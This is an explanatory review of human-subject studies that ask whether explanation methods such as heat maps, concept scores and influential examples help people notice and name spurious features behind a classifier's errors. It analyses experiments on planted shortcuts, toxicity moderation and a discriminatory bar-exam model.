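# Can People Identify the Causes of a Black-Box Model's Failures? The Evidence from Human Studies

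## What counts as the cause of a model's failure, and how can an answer be checked?

A black-box model is a machine-learning model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal computation they cannot easily follow. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. When a model makes an error, somebody has to work out why, and the field of explainable AI builds tools to help, such as heat maps, lists of important inputs and altered examples. Controlled experiments have tested whether people who have these tools actually find the cause. Many of these experiments date from 2016 to 2023 and used image classifiers or small tables of data; newer ones also study language models. To interpret the results, readers need a fairly exact idea of what "the cause" means and how an experimenter could know it.

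Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans. For each loan, the model receives features, which are properties of the input that it can use: income, outstanding debt, years in the present job, age and postcode. Each loan also has a label, repaid or defaulted, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels well. Most of the bank's loans in the harbour district came through one dishonest broker, who forged payslips for people who could never have repaid. The broker is gone, but a harbour postcode still predicts default in the bank's records, so the model learns to give harbour applicants lower scores. Postcode is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The model then rejects a nurse from the harbour district who would have repaid her loan.

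A feature is a feature-specific cause of an erroneous output if changing it, with the rest of the input held fixed, would have changed that output. An applicant's postcode, for example, may seem the obvious cause of an error but not meet this definition. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's decision on applicant *x*, and let *x*′ be the same applicant with a new value for feature *j* only. Then *j* caused the error if *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*).

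The bank can run this test on many applicants at once. Suppose it takes 100 past applications and finds that changing only the postcode flips 30 decisions, while changing only the age flips 2. The model therefore relies heavily on postcode and very little on age. But these flip rates don't show why the model rejected the nurse. When the bank changes her postcode, the model still rejects her. When it changes her years in her present job from zero to five, the model approves her, because she had moved to another hospital only last month. So her postcode did not cause her rejection, even though it affects many other decisions. Similarly, age did cause the outcome for the two applicants whose decisions flipped when it was changed, even though it rarely affects the model's decisions.

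The test has three limitations. Its result depends on the replacement value, because changing a harbour postcode to one in a neighbouring district with an equally bad record might not change the decision. Holding the other features fixed can also produce an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with twenty years in the same job, and the model's output for that applicant may mean very little. If an applicant's harbour postcode and new job were each enough for a rejection, changing only one would not change the decision. The test would then find no cause, even though the two features together produced the outcome, and the bank would have to change both to detect their effect.

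Flip rates can also mislead because they don't show whether a feature moves a model's output in a consistent direction. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, measured flip rates for a classifier of computer-drawn animals. Changing the irrelevant background flipped 2.6% of predictions, not far below the 3.9% for the shape of the animals' blocks, which did carry a bias. But a straight-line fit on shape accounted for about 31% of the variance in how the model's score changed, while a fit on background accounted for less than 1%. It would be odd to say that a model relies on a feature that changes its output in no particular direction.

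### The feature and the fault behind it

Correctly identifying the feature behind a failure does not explain how the model came to depend on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort faults by where they enter, whether in the training data, the model itself, or the input at the time of use. The broker's forged payslips skewed the bank's training data. Wrong labels are another fault in the data, and could arise if a software migration recorded some repaid loans as defaults. The model itself can be faulty if, for example, a bug resets some of its weights, the numbers set by training, to their starting values. A sound model can also receive an unfamiliar input, such as an application from a farmer who earns once a year when every applicant in the training data drew a monthly salary.

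The distinction matters because different faults can involve the same feature. If the migration errors fell mostly on harbour loans, the model would mark down harbour applicants just as it does after the broker's fraud, and the flip test would give the same result. But the bank would have to correct labels after the migration errors and find more representative loans after the fraud. With reset weights, the test might pick out a different feature for every applicant, and none of those features would help the bank repair the model.

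Some faults are also easier than others to detect without an explanation. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) points out that damaged weights make a model's predictions wrong, so ordinary accuracy monitoring is enough to detect them. A spurious feature tends to leave the predictions right for the wrong reasons, and accuracy on similar data will not reveal it, so an explanation should be more useful there. But an explanation that works for one fault may not work for another. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps picked out a spurious background. When training images were mislabelled, however, the maps looked much the same whether the model had trained on the right label or the wrong one, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical).

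### What people see when a model "explains" itself

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. For the nurse it might be a short table, with a large negative number beside "years in present job". For an image it is usually a heat map over the pixels. Some methods take the scores from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The widely used LIME method fits a simple model to the black-box model's behaviour near the input and takes the scores from that simple model. Neither procedure is the flip test, so a high score is at best evidence of a feature-specific cause. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) also stresses that a heat map shows where to look in an image but not what matters there. For example, it can show that a classifier uses a fox's ears without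 showing whether it uses their width or their pointedness.

Concept-based explanations relate a model's output to properties that people have words for. In the standard example, a network classifies a photograph as a zebra, and the explanation refers to stripes. The method represents the concept as a direction in the network's internal activations and measures how strongly the image's activations align with that direction, using a dot product. Early versions needed a person to define each concept. Later versions extract candidate concepts automatically, but a person then has to interpret them.

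A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model's output would differ, such as "with two more years in your present job, you would have received the loan". This comes close to the interventional definition of a cause, but a counterfactual may change several features at once, in which case it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The changes are easy to write down for tables of data but harder to produce for images. Sixt and colleagues used a network that runs in both directions. It turns a picture into a list of numbers *z*, which a linear classifier with weights *w* scores. Adding a multiple *αw* to *z* shifts the score by exactly *α* times the squared length of *w*, and running the network backwards turns the new list into a picture again. A row of such pictures shows how the image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

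Example-based explanations consist of other cases. Some use similar cases. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) explained a simulated AI's judgement of a meal's fat content by showing four other plates that it treated as alike. Others use the training cases that most influenced the output, as estimated by a technique called influence functions. If a harbour applicant did lose the loan because of the postcode, a list of influential cases might consist almost entirely of the broker's old clients. The list would then point to the fault behind the model's use of the postcode.

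Any of these explanations can fail in two ways. It may lack faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes, or it may be faithful but useless. Colin and colleagues give the extreme case of handing a person all the model's parameters, which is a complete description but doesn't help anyone. Plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation seems to a person, is separate from both. Most loan officers would find it plausible that the nurse was rejected because of her debts, even though that explanation would be false.

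### Five tasks that studies run together

"Understanding the model's mistake" can mean at least five things, and experiments have measured all of them under similar names. For a loan officer at the bank they would be:

1. Noticing a wrong output: she sees that the nurse should have had the loan.
2. Predicting the model's output: given a new application, she can say what the model will decide.
3. Judging the model defective: she concludes that the bank should not use it as it stands.
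4. Naming the responsible feature: she says that the new job, and not the postcode, cost the nurse the loan.
5. Repairing the model: she or a colleague changes the data or the model so that the error stops and nothing else gets worse.

An officer who can recognise a good applicant can notice a wrong output without knowing anything about the model. But a model that is right for the wrong reasons may produce no wrong output for her to notice. In a 54-person study, Adebayo and colleagues found that participants judged models mainly by their predicted labels, even when shown heat maps.

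An officer could predict the bank's model quite well with a false theory of it, although prediction looks like a stronger test and researchers often treat it as a stand-in for understanding in general. If harbour applicants happen to have low incomes, for example, an officer who believes the model penalises low incomes will make many correct predictions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a highlighted stretch and asked which of two classes an AI would assign. The true rule was whether the highlighted stretch held a peak or a valley. Among the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting, mean accuracy was 69%, against 50% for guessing. When asked what the AI used, only 14 of the 51 named peaks and valleys, while 31 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 6 named no pattern. Some of those who named the wrong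 pattern had still predicted accurately. A few of them may have grasped the rule without being able to put it into words, but a person who has to report a defect to an engineer must be able to describe it.

How well an explanation helps people predict a model's output is also an unreliable guide to how well it helps them notice errors. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict a simulated AI's verdict on the fat content of plates of food, accuracy was 64% whether the explanation showed similar plates or listed the recognised ingredients. In a separate experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's recommendation available. When that recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% of the time with the ingredient list. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, which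 they can skip when making their own decision.

People can also name the feature a model relies on without condemning the model. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew that it was biased. They may have thought the bias harmless, or the model good enough on balance. A question about deployment measures people's standards as well as their understanding. One of the set-ups that Idahl and colleagues describe asks the same participants what the model's wrong reasons are and whether they would trust it. A study of that sort has to report the two answers separately for readers to learn much from it.

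A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. If the bank correctly identifies the postcode as the cause and deletes it, the retrained model could use the branch code instead, which carries the same information. Studies usually measure a repair by the change in performance on test data, which is reasonable if the test data are free of the fault. But if the test data also include the broker's loans, deleting the postcode will make the model look worse.

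### How an experimenter can know the right answer

To score the fourth task, the experimenter must know which feature was responsible, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. The reason, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of heat maps, is that a correct explanation depends on the particular model, which may have learned shortcuts far from human intuition. Asking people to mark the important evidence does not help, because their marks show what a person would use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about text, where the words annotators highlight cannot establish what a model relied on.

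So experimenters plant the cause themselves by building a defect into the training data, training a model on it, and checking that the model learned it. Idahl and colleagues deleted every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film-review sentences, so that the word became a sign of praise. The resulting model scored 47.5% on test sentences containing "movie", no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues put all their birds in front of sky and all their dogs in front of bamboo, then showed the classifier backgrounds with no animal. It sorted 97% of them into the expected classes.

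Everything else depends on that check, because a model may not use a planted cue if something easier is available. Recent work also treats reliance as a matter of degree. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trains a separate classifier at each step. The classifiers relied on the block more as it became more common. In *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a planted hospital marker moved a medical classifier from relying mostly on text (71.7%, by the paper's own measure) to relying mostly on the image (77.7%).

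Some studies infer from a model's accuracy that it relies on the intended features, without checking directly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* does this for geometric shapes on busy backgrounds, where its models reach about 99% accuracy. Baer and colleagues object to this kind of inference in general, because a model can be highly accurate without using the intended features. They avoided the problem by using a rule they had written as the "AI" instead of a model. This made the right answer certain, but it also made their "AI" somewhat unlike any system that people actually use.

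Planting a defect has its own drawbacks. If the cue is too conspicuous, people can find it by looking at the inputs, without the explanation. Sixt and colleagues complain that objects pasted onto new backgrounds look artificial enough to reveal the cue. The choice of cases also matters. The "movie" defect affected fewer than 3.3% of the sentences, so a person sampling at random would seldom see it, yet many experiments show participants only cases that contain the defect. In practice, finding those cases is a large part of the work, so Idahl and colleagues are right that showing only such cases makes explanations look more useful than they are.

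Even when the correct answer is known, a participant's score must be compared with a baseline. One baseline is guessing, and its success rate depends on the form of the question. Someone who must pick the one responsible feature out of five will be right 20% of the time by luck. Someone who marks each of the five as relevant or irrelevant will average 50% by tossing a coin, but if only one feature is relevant, she can score 80% by marking everything irrelevant. Prior knowledge can also raise a score. Colin and colleagues used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them, and they chose pictures so that it was right on half and wrong on half. A participant who only recognised the animal would therefore predict the classifier's answers no better than chance.

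The other comparison is with people who saw no explanation, because participants learn a good deal from watching inputs and outputs and from their own sense of the task. Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who trained without them, testing both on new pictures with no explanation shown. After the last husky session, people who trained with one heat-map method (Grad-CAM) scored 84.1% and those who trained without explanations scored 62.9%, a ratio of about 1.34. Another group saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier, to test whether any coloured picture would help by making people pay more attention. They scored 61.4%, so attention alone does not explain the gain. When the task used pictures of two kinds of fox, and the model had misclassified half the pictures, no method beat training without explanations.

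The effect a study can isolate depends on what its control group lacks. In the meal experiment, people with no AI answered 46% of the questions correctly, people with bare recommendations 68%, and people with recommendations and explanations 74%. If the study had included only the first and last groups, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points, although 22 of those came with the recommendations. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), a study of decisions on bar-exam candidates, even the baseline group read basic facts about the model's origin. Comparing that group with one that also saw accuracy statistics can isolate the effect of the statistics, but not of explanation as such.

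Many studies have instead asked participants how satisfied they were. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that a large part of the literature does this. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such measures capture users' opinions and not whether the explanation works for a given problem. Ratings are useful because people may ignore a tool they dislike, but they are a poor substitute for a test score. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with no explanations, with empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous") or with informative ones that named the tactic. Test scores were higher after informative explanations than after empty ones, though not significantly higher than after none. Satisfaction did not differ detectably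 between the groups, but with about thirty people in each, the study could have missed a modest difference.

The meal experiment gives stronger evidence because most participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they had caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and outside an experiment users cannot know whether it is.

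## Do explanations help people notice that a model relies on the wrong thing?

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test data often contain the same correlations as the training data. Accuracy checks therefore tend to miss a model's reliance on a spurious feature, and the obvious alternative is to use explanations of the model's outputs.

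In 2020 and again in 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran studies with human testers to see whether explanations help people notice that a model relies on the wrong thing. They concluded in both papers that the explanations largely failed, but the data are less negative than the abstracts.

### Fifty-four testers and a dog classifier

In the 2020 study, 54 people from a university mailing list acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. The testers saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, each with the classifier's label and a heat map. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell to customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reason by choosing one of four prepared answers or writing their own.

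The classifiers sorted dogs into ten breeds, and one of them was sound. To make a second one rely on a spurious cue, the researchers gave each breed its own background in the training images, with beagles in a canyon and Great Pyrenees in snow. A third had trained on randomly shuffled labels, and a fourth had lost the trained weights of its last layer. In the remaining condition, a sound classifier received images of breeds that were not in its training data.

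The heat maps came from three methods. The first shows the plain gradient, the second (SmoothGrad) averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image, and the third (Integrated Gradients) adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The table gives the median ratings reported by Adebayo and colleagues, with means in brackets.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
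|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

The abstract's claim that participants failed to identify defective models using the heat maps fits only the last column, where the spurious model was rated slightly higher than the sound one. In the other two, its mean rating was 1.5 and 1.8 points lower. The labels can't have given testers much reason to mark the spurious model down, because the dogs appeared on the backgrounds it had learned, so its labels were presumably mostly right. With each of the three methods, a majority said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. By their own account, then, many testers had noticed something wrong in the maps, but they didn't reject the spurious model as firmly as the other defective ones, and some still recommended it.

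The claim that people rely on predictions comes from those other models. The classifier with shuffled labels received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and testers overwhelmingly gave its predictions as their reason. (The paper assigns the 2 to SmoothGrad, which can't be right, because a median of 2 requires a mean of at least 1.5 and the paper reports a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad. The 2 probably belongs to Integrated Gradients.) Wrong predictions also led testers to give low ratings to the model with the reset layer and the one that received unfamiliar breeds.

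This is unsurprising, because a ten-breed classifier trained on shuffled labels should be right about one time in ten, and anyone who can recognise the breeds will see that it's broken. A tester who can reject the model from its wrong labels doesn't need to study the heat map, so these conditions can't show whether she could have used it. The researchers suspect that familiarity with the dogs encouraged participants to rely on the labels, and they leave open what would happen in a task where participants have no expertise.

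The study also had no group that saw predictions without heat maps. Some testers may have become suspicious of the spurious model just from seeing dogs against odd backgrounds, so the maps may not account for all of the 1.5-point drop.

### Planting a signal and checking that the model uses it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing control group and also varied what people knew in advance. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a trained network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the image that nobody has told her about. The researchers wanted to know why people in several user studies had struggled to find such faults, when earlier demonstrations, such as the wolf classifier that relied on snow, had suggested that explanations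 would expose them.

The researchers planted three signals: a text tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays sorted into five bone-age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dogs. In training, each signal appeared with only one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the pre-puberty children.

To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they defined a spurious score:

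*S*(*c*, *j*) = P( *f*(*x* + *c*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an image without the signal, *x* + *c* is the same image with signal *c* added, and *j* is the class that the signal accompanied in training. The score is the share of images that move into class *j* when the signal is added, among images that the model had put in some other class. Suppose the model places 200 untagged hands in other age groups, and pasting in the tag sends 180 of them to pre-puberty. The score is then 0.9. This is the flip test from the loan example, except that it counts only flips towards one class. (*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers in a related way but leaves the texts unedited. It checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often when a cue is present and the true label contradicts it than when the cue is absent.)

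The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. A model with a score of 0.4 fits neither description, although such moderate reliance is quite plausible in practice. The study therefore tested the explanations on a rather easy version of the problem.

Three measures then compare heat maps using an index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. The paper's rule of thumb is that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

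- The known-signal measure takes the spurious model's map of a tagged image and compares it with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. High values are good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of an untagged image with the normal model's map of the same image. If the two look alike, a person who only has untagged images will see nothing amiss, so high values are bad.
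- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. High values are again bad, because the normal model then looks as guilty as the spurious one. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal tag-only map.

Adebayo and colleagues report these values for the bone-age task. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative contributions during the backward pass through the network.

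| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Tag, normal model against ideal map | Blur, known | Blur, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

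In the known-signal columns, the map highlights the tag reasonably well if the engineer has a tagged image, but it barely highlights a blurred background.

The unknown-signal values are harder to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. Three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own guide, so the spurious model's maps of untagged hands look quite different from the normal model's. Only Guided Backpropagation fits the conclusion well. The conclusion can still be defended, because two normal networks that start training from different random weights will also produce somewhat different maps, and without knowing how different, one can't say that 0.37 indicates a problem. The engineer can't even measure this similarity, because she has only one model and no normal one to compare it with.

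The false-alarm results seem more damaging. On the dog photographs, gradient maps of the spurious model had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal tag-only map, while those of the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.76. With the other three methods, the spurious model scored higher, but by no more than 0.07. A brightly highlighted tag on a dog photograph is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses the tag. The gap between the models was generally wider on the X-rays.

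The paper tests two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept-based method, requires a person to define each concept. When the researchers tested for the spurious signals by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they gave it only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions ranked more tagged images near the top for the spurious model when the query image had a tag. But the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, a common quality check for such rankings, also improved for the spurious models, so anyone who relied on it would have become more confident in a defective model.

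### Two hundred testers, some of them warned

In the human part of the study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. Participants saw predictions alone or with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images. The table gives their median ratings, and asterisks mark the results that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant.

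| Shown with predictions | Normal model, unwarned | Spurious model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper concludes that no method was effective for unwarned testers. However, it also says an effective explanation should make people less likely to recommend a model that relies on a spurious signal, and all three methods did this at least slightly. The testers' median rating for the spurious model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without, and all three differences were significant.

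A lower rating for the spurious model is useful only if it is specific to that model, because an explanation could make people more negative about every model. Influential images seem to have had this effect, since unwarned testers who saw them gave both models a median rating of 3. Unwarned testers with no explanation gave both models a 4, while those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious model a 3. Those two methods therefore did help people tell the models apart, although by only one step on a coarse scale. Medians of whole numbers can also hide differences. The paper reports a significant difference between unwarned testers' ratings of the normal model with and without SmoothGrad, even though both medians were 4.

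The explanations were therefore "ineffective" in the sense that the typical tester did not reject the spurious model. If the company needs a yes or a no, a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, is not enough to stop the sale, so from its point of view the explanations failed. But a tester at a real company who had gone from "probably" to "not sure" might ask for more tests, and the study had no way to record that.

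Warning people helped less than one would expect. Among warned testers, only those with TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median below 3. Warned testers with no explanation even rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, 4 to 3. It's also unclear whether the warning was general or specific, which matters because being told to watch for shortcuts helps much less than being told about a tag. The paper describes warned testers in one place as having been told of potential spurious signals and in another as having prior knowledge of the signal.

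None of these ratings shows that a tester knew the cause. Someone can mark a model down because its heat maps look messy. That probably happened in the 2020 study, where the same sound model earned a mean rating of 3.88 with gradient maps and 2.81 with Integrated Gradients. The difference must have come from how the maps looked. People can also make the opposite error. Participants in the pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues knew that a model was biased and still called it fit for use. The reasons that testers chose in 2020 are better evidence, but "it did not highlight the part I expected" is much less specific than "it is using the canyon".

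### Is the information in the explanation at all?

An explanation can fail an unwarned tester because it contains no trace of the fault, or because it contains a trace that she doesn't recognise. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue for the latter in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a direct reply to the 2022 study.

They first criticize the three measures. On simple drawings of hearts and ovals with a planted stripe, they constructed ideal heat maps and heat maps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-signal measure, the scores were 0.991 and 0.996. It is hard to learn anything from a measure that gives a perfect explanation and noise nearly the same score. The drawings are much simpler than X-rays, where the scores did spread out more, so this criticism may not fully apply there. Their other criticism,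 which does apply to X-rays, is that the measures use a different kind of similarity for each type of explanation, so nobody can use them to compare a heat map with a list of training images.

Their alternative replaces the human tester with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the second classifier to tell, from a single explanation, which kind of model it came from. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

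The idea has a basis in information theory. The classifier's average loss, in bits, is

loss = 1 − *D* + *E*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious models and those of normal models, and *E* is the amount by which the classifier falls short of the best possible guesser. *D* is 0 if the two kinds of model produce explanations with the same distribution, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. With a perfect classifier, *E* would be 0 and the loss would reveal *D* exactly. Real classifiers fell too far short for that, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy.

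The classifier identified the spurious models from Integrated Gradients heat maps 98.7% to 100% of the time on one set of computer-drawn shapes, depending on the signal, and 72% to 83% of the time on another. Across both sets, it identified them 68% to 89% of the time from influential training images and 57% to 74% of the time from extracted concepts. In the first set, it still succeeded at least 98% of the time with heat maps of images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it accompanied, although the researchers could see no obvious difference in those maps. Their claim that every method beat chance on every kind of image is slightly too strong, because the weakest figure is 53.2% and the margins of error run up to four points.

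A trace of the fault can therefore be present even in explanations of ordinary images, which fits the weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured between spurious and normal models on untagged X-rays. But the trace may not help the engineer, who has one model and no labels. The second classifier learned from explanations of 140 models, each labelled spurious or normal, and all the spurious ones shared the signal used in the test. To build such a classifier, she would have to know the signal already, and then she could paste it into some images and compute the spurious score. A classifier that learned from tags and could also recognise blurs would be far more useful, but Cardozo and colleagues trained each one for a single signal. They also had no human participants. Their view that people can't see these traces is plausible, but it rests on their own inspection of the maps. Perhaps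 people could learn to see some of the traces with practice.

### Suspected and unsuspected causes

Much of the reason that studies in this literature seem to conflict is that in some of them somebody already suspects the right feature, and in others nobody does. Heat maps, influence functions and TCAV all test a hypothesis that the engineer has to supply. To catch the hospital tag with a heat map, she has to look at a tagged image and ask for the map of the class that the tag accompanies. With influence functions, she has to start from a tagged image and notice that the top-ranked training images also have tags. With TCAV, she has to include "hospital tag" among the concepts and collect examples of it.

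She might come across the tag by luck. Suppose that one X-ray in fifty has a tag and she inspects the maps of twenty, chosen at random. The chance that none has a tag is 0.98^20, or about two in three. If she does see a tagged one, she still has to pay attention to the tag, and the false-alarm results suggest that the map might highlight it even if the model doesn't rely on it.

But once she suspects the tag, she hardly needs an explanation, because the spurious score tests her suspicion more directly than a heat map can. This weakens the case for explanations as a safeguard, since they work best in a situation where a simpler test works better. They keep an advantage when the suspected feature is hard to edit. Changing the bone structure of a hand without altering anything else is much harder than pasting in a tag, which takes a few lines of code. Explanations could also be useful for raising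 suspicions in the first place, though some recent work uses software for this. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does so for a classifier that predicts applause when a recording contains laughter.

### When the output itself is wrong

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether explanations help with the more modest task of noticing individual wrong answers. They recruited 480 online workers, 80 in each of six conditions. The workers read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed what share of people would call each one toxic, in four bands: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or over three quarters. The researchers knew the answers because they had already asked a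 separate group of 108 workers about the comments.

Some workers also saw a model's prediction, and some saw red highlighting on the words that the model had treated as toxic. The researchers deliberately picked many comments that the model had got wrong, so it was right on only 37.5% of the comments used, and the instructions warned workers that it was not entirely reliable. This choice was sensible because when a model is better than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by leading them to agree with the model. Here, workers could only gain by telling the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

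Highlighting words did not make workers more accurate. Their accuracy was 54.4% with no help, 52.5% with the model's prediction, and 52.4% with the prediction and highlighting. They agreed with the model 53.5% of the time without highlighting and 53.3% with it. Workers did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, and highlighting made no significant difference to this. Carton and colleagues designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so a large benefit is unlikely, though they could have missed a small one. Two other ways of choosing the highlighted words did no better. Among workers who saw predictions, highlighting cut the average time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds.

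Highlighting without a prediction also changed the kind of mistake people made. Compared with workers who had no help, those who saw it missed more toxic comments (35.3% against 27.6%) but wrongly marked fewer harmless ones as toxic (13.3% against 17.9%). This may be because the model highlights the words it classifies as toxic, so it highlights little or nothing in a comment it classifies as harmless. If the model has missed an insult, the worker gets no prompt to read carefully when she most needs one. When a word is highlighted, she can at least see it and disagree. The engineer who inspects only untagged X-rays has a similar problem, because the images she sees don't contain the evidence she needs.

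Free-text explanations may do better at this task. *BiasX* (2023) gave content moderators free-text explanations of the prejudice that a post might imply. In an experiment with over 450 participants, these helped people detect subtly toxic posts, and the paper contrasts this with the results for highlighted words. However, these explanations describe the post, so they can help a moderator overrule a bad decision without showing her which features the classifier used.

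### More explanation and less suspicion

Explanations can also make a defect harder to notice. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* describes a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, while predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time. Each of 83 participants reviewed eight candidates, and all the information they saw was true, but none of it revealed the model's rule. The baseline group saw little beyond the candidate's profile and the decision. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and short profiles of similar candidates.

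People who saw the most information agreed with the model on 82.6% of decisions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were following the model in 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written comments, more than in either of the other groups. Among the fairness ratings, only the question about race showed a significant difference, with a mean of 3.9 out of 7 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in each of the others.

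The researchers chose this material to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show what effect an honest explanation would have. They deliberately left out a list of the model's feature scores, which would have had race and gender at the top. Still, a well-meaning designer could easily produce a similar screen, since accuracy figures and profiles of similar cases are ordinary things to show.

Unlike the deployment ratings, participants' written comments make it possible to distinguish noticing a problem from knowing its cause. Far more participants noticed a problem than identified its cause. Three of the 83 gave a partly correct account of what drove the predictions, for example by naming race together with family income, and nobody gave a fully correct one.

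## Can people name the feature that misleads a model?

An early experiment made naming the cause look easy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

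The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels but no explanations. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might use. Twelve students mentioned it before seeing the explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

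No separate group took a second look without explanations, so some of the 13 students who named snow only after seeing them might have done so anyway. The two mislabelled animals were enough to reveal the answer, and being asked the same question twice suggests that the first answer missed something. Colin and colleagues object to a similar design in another study because participants who always see the plain items first learn from them. Still, a second look alone is unlikely to have persuaded 13 of the remaining 15 students. The scoring was also lenient. Evaluators counted snow even when it was one of several guesses, as it was for every student who mentioned it before seeing the explanations.

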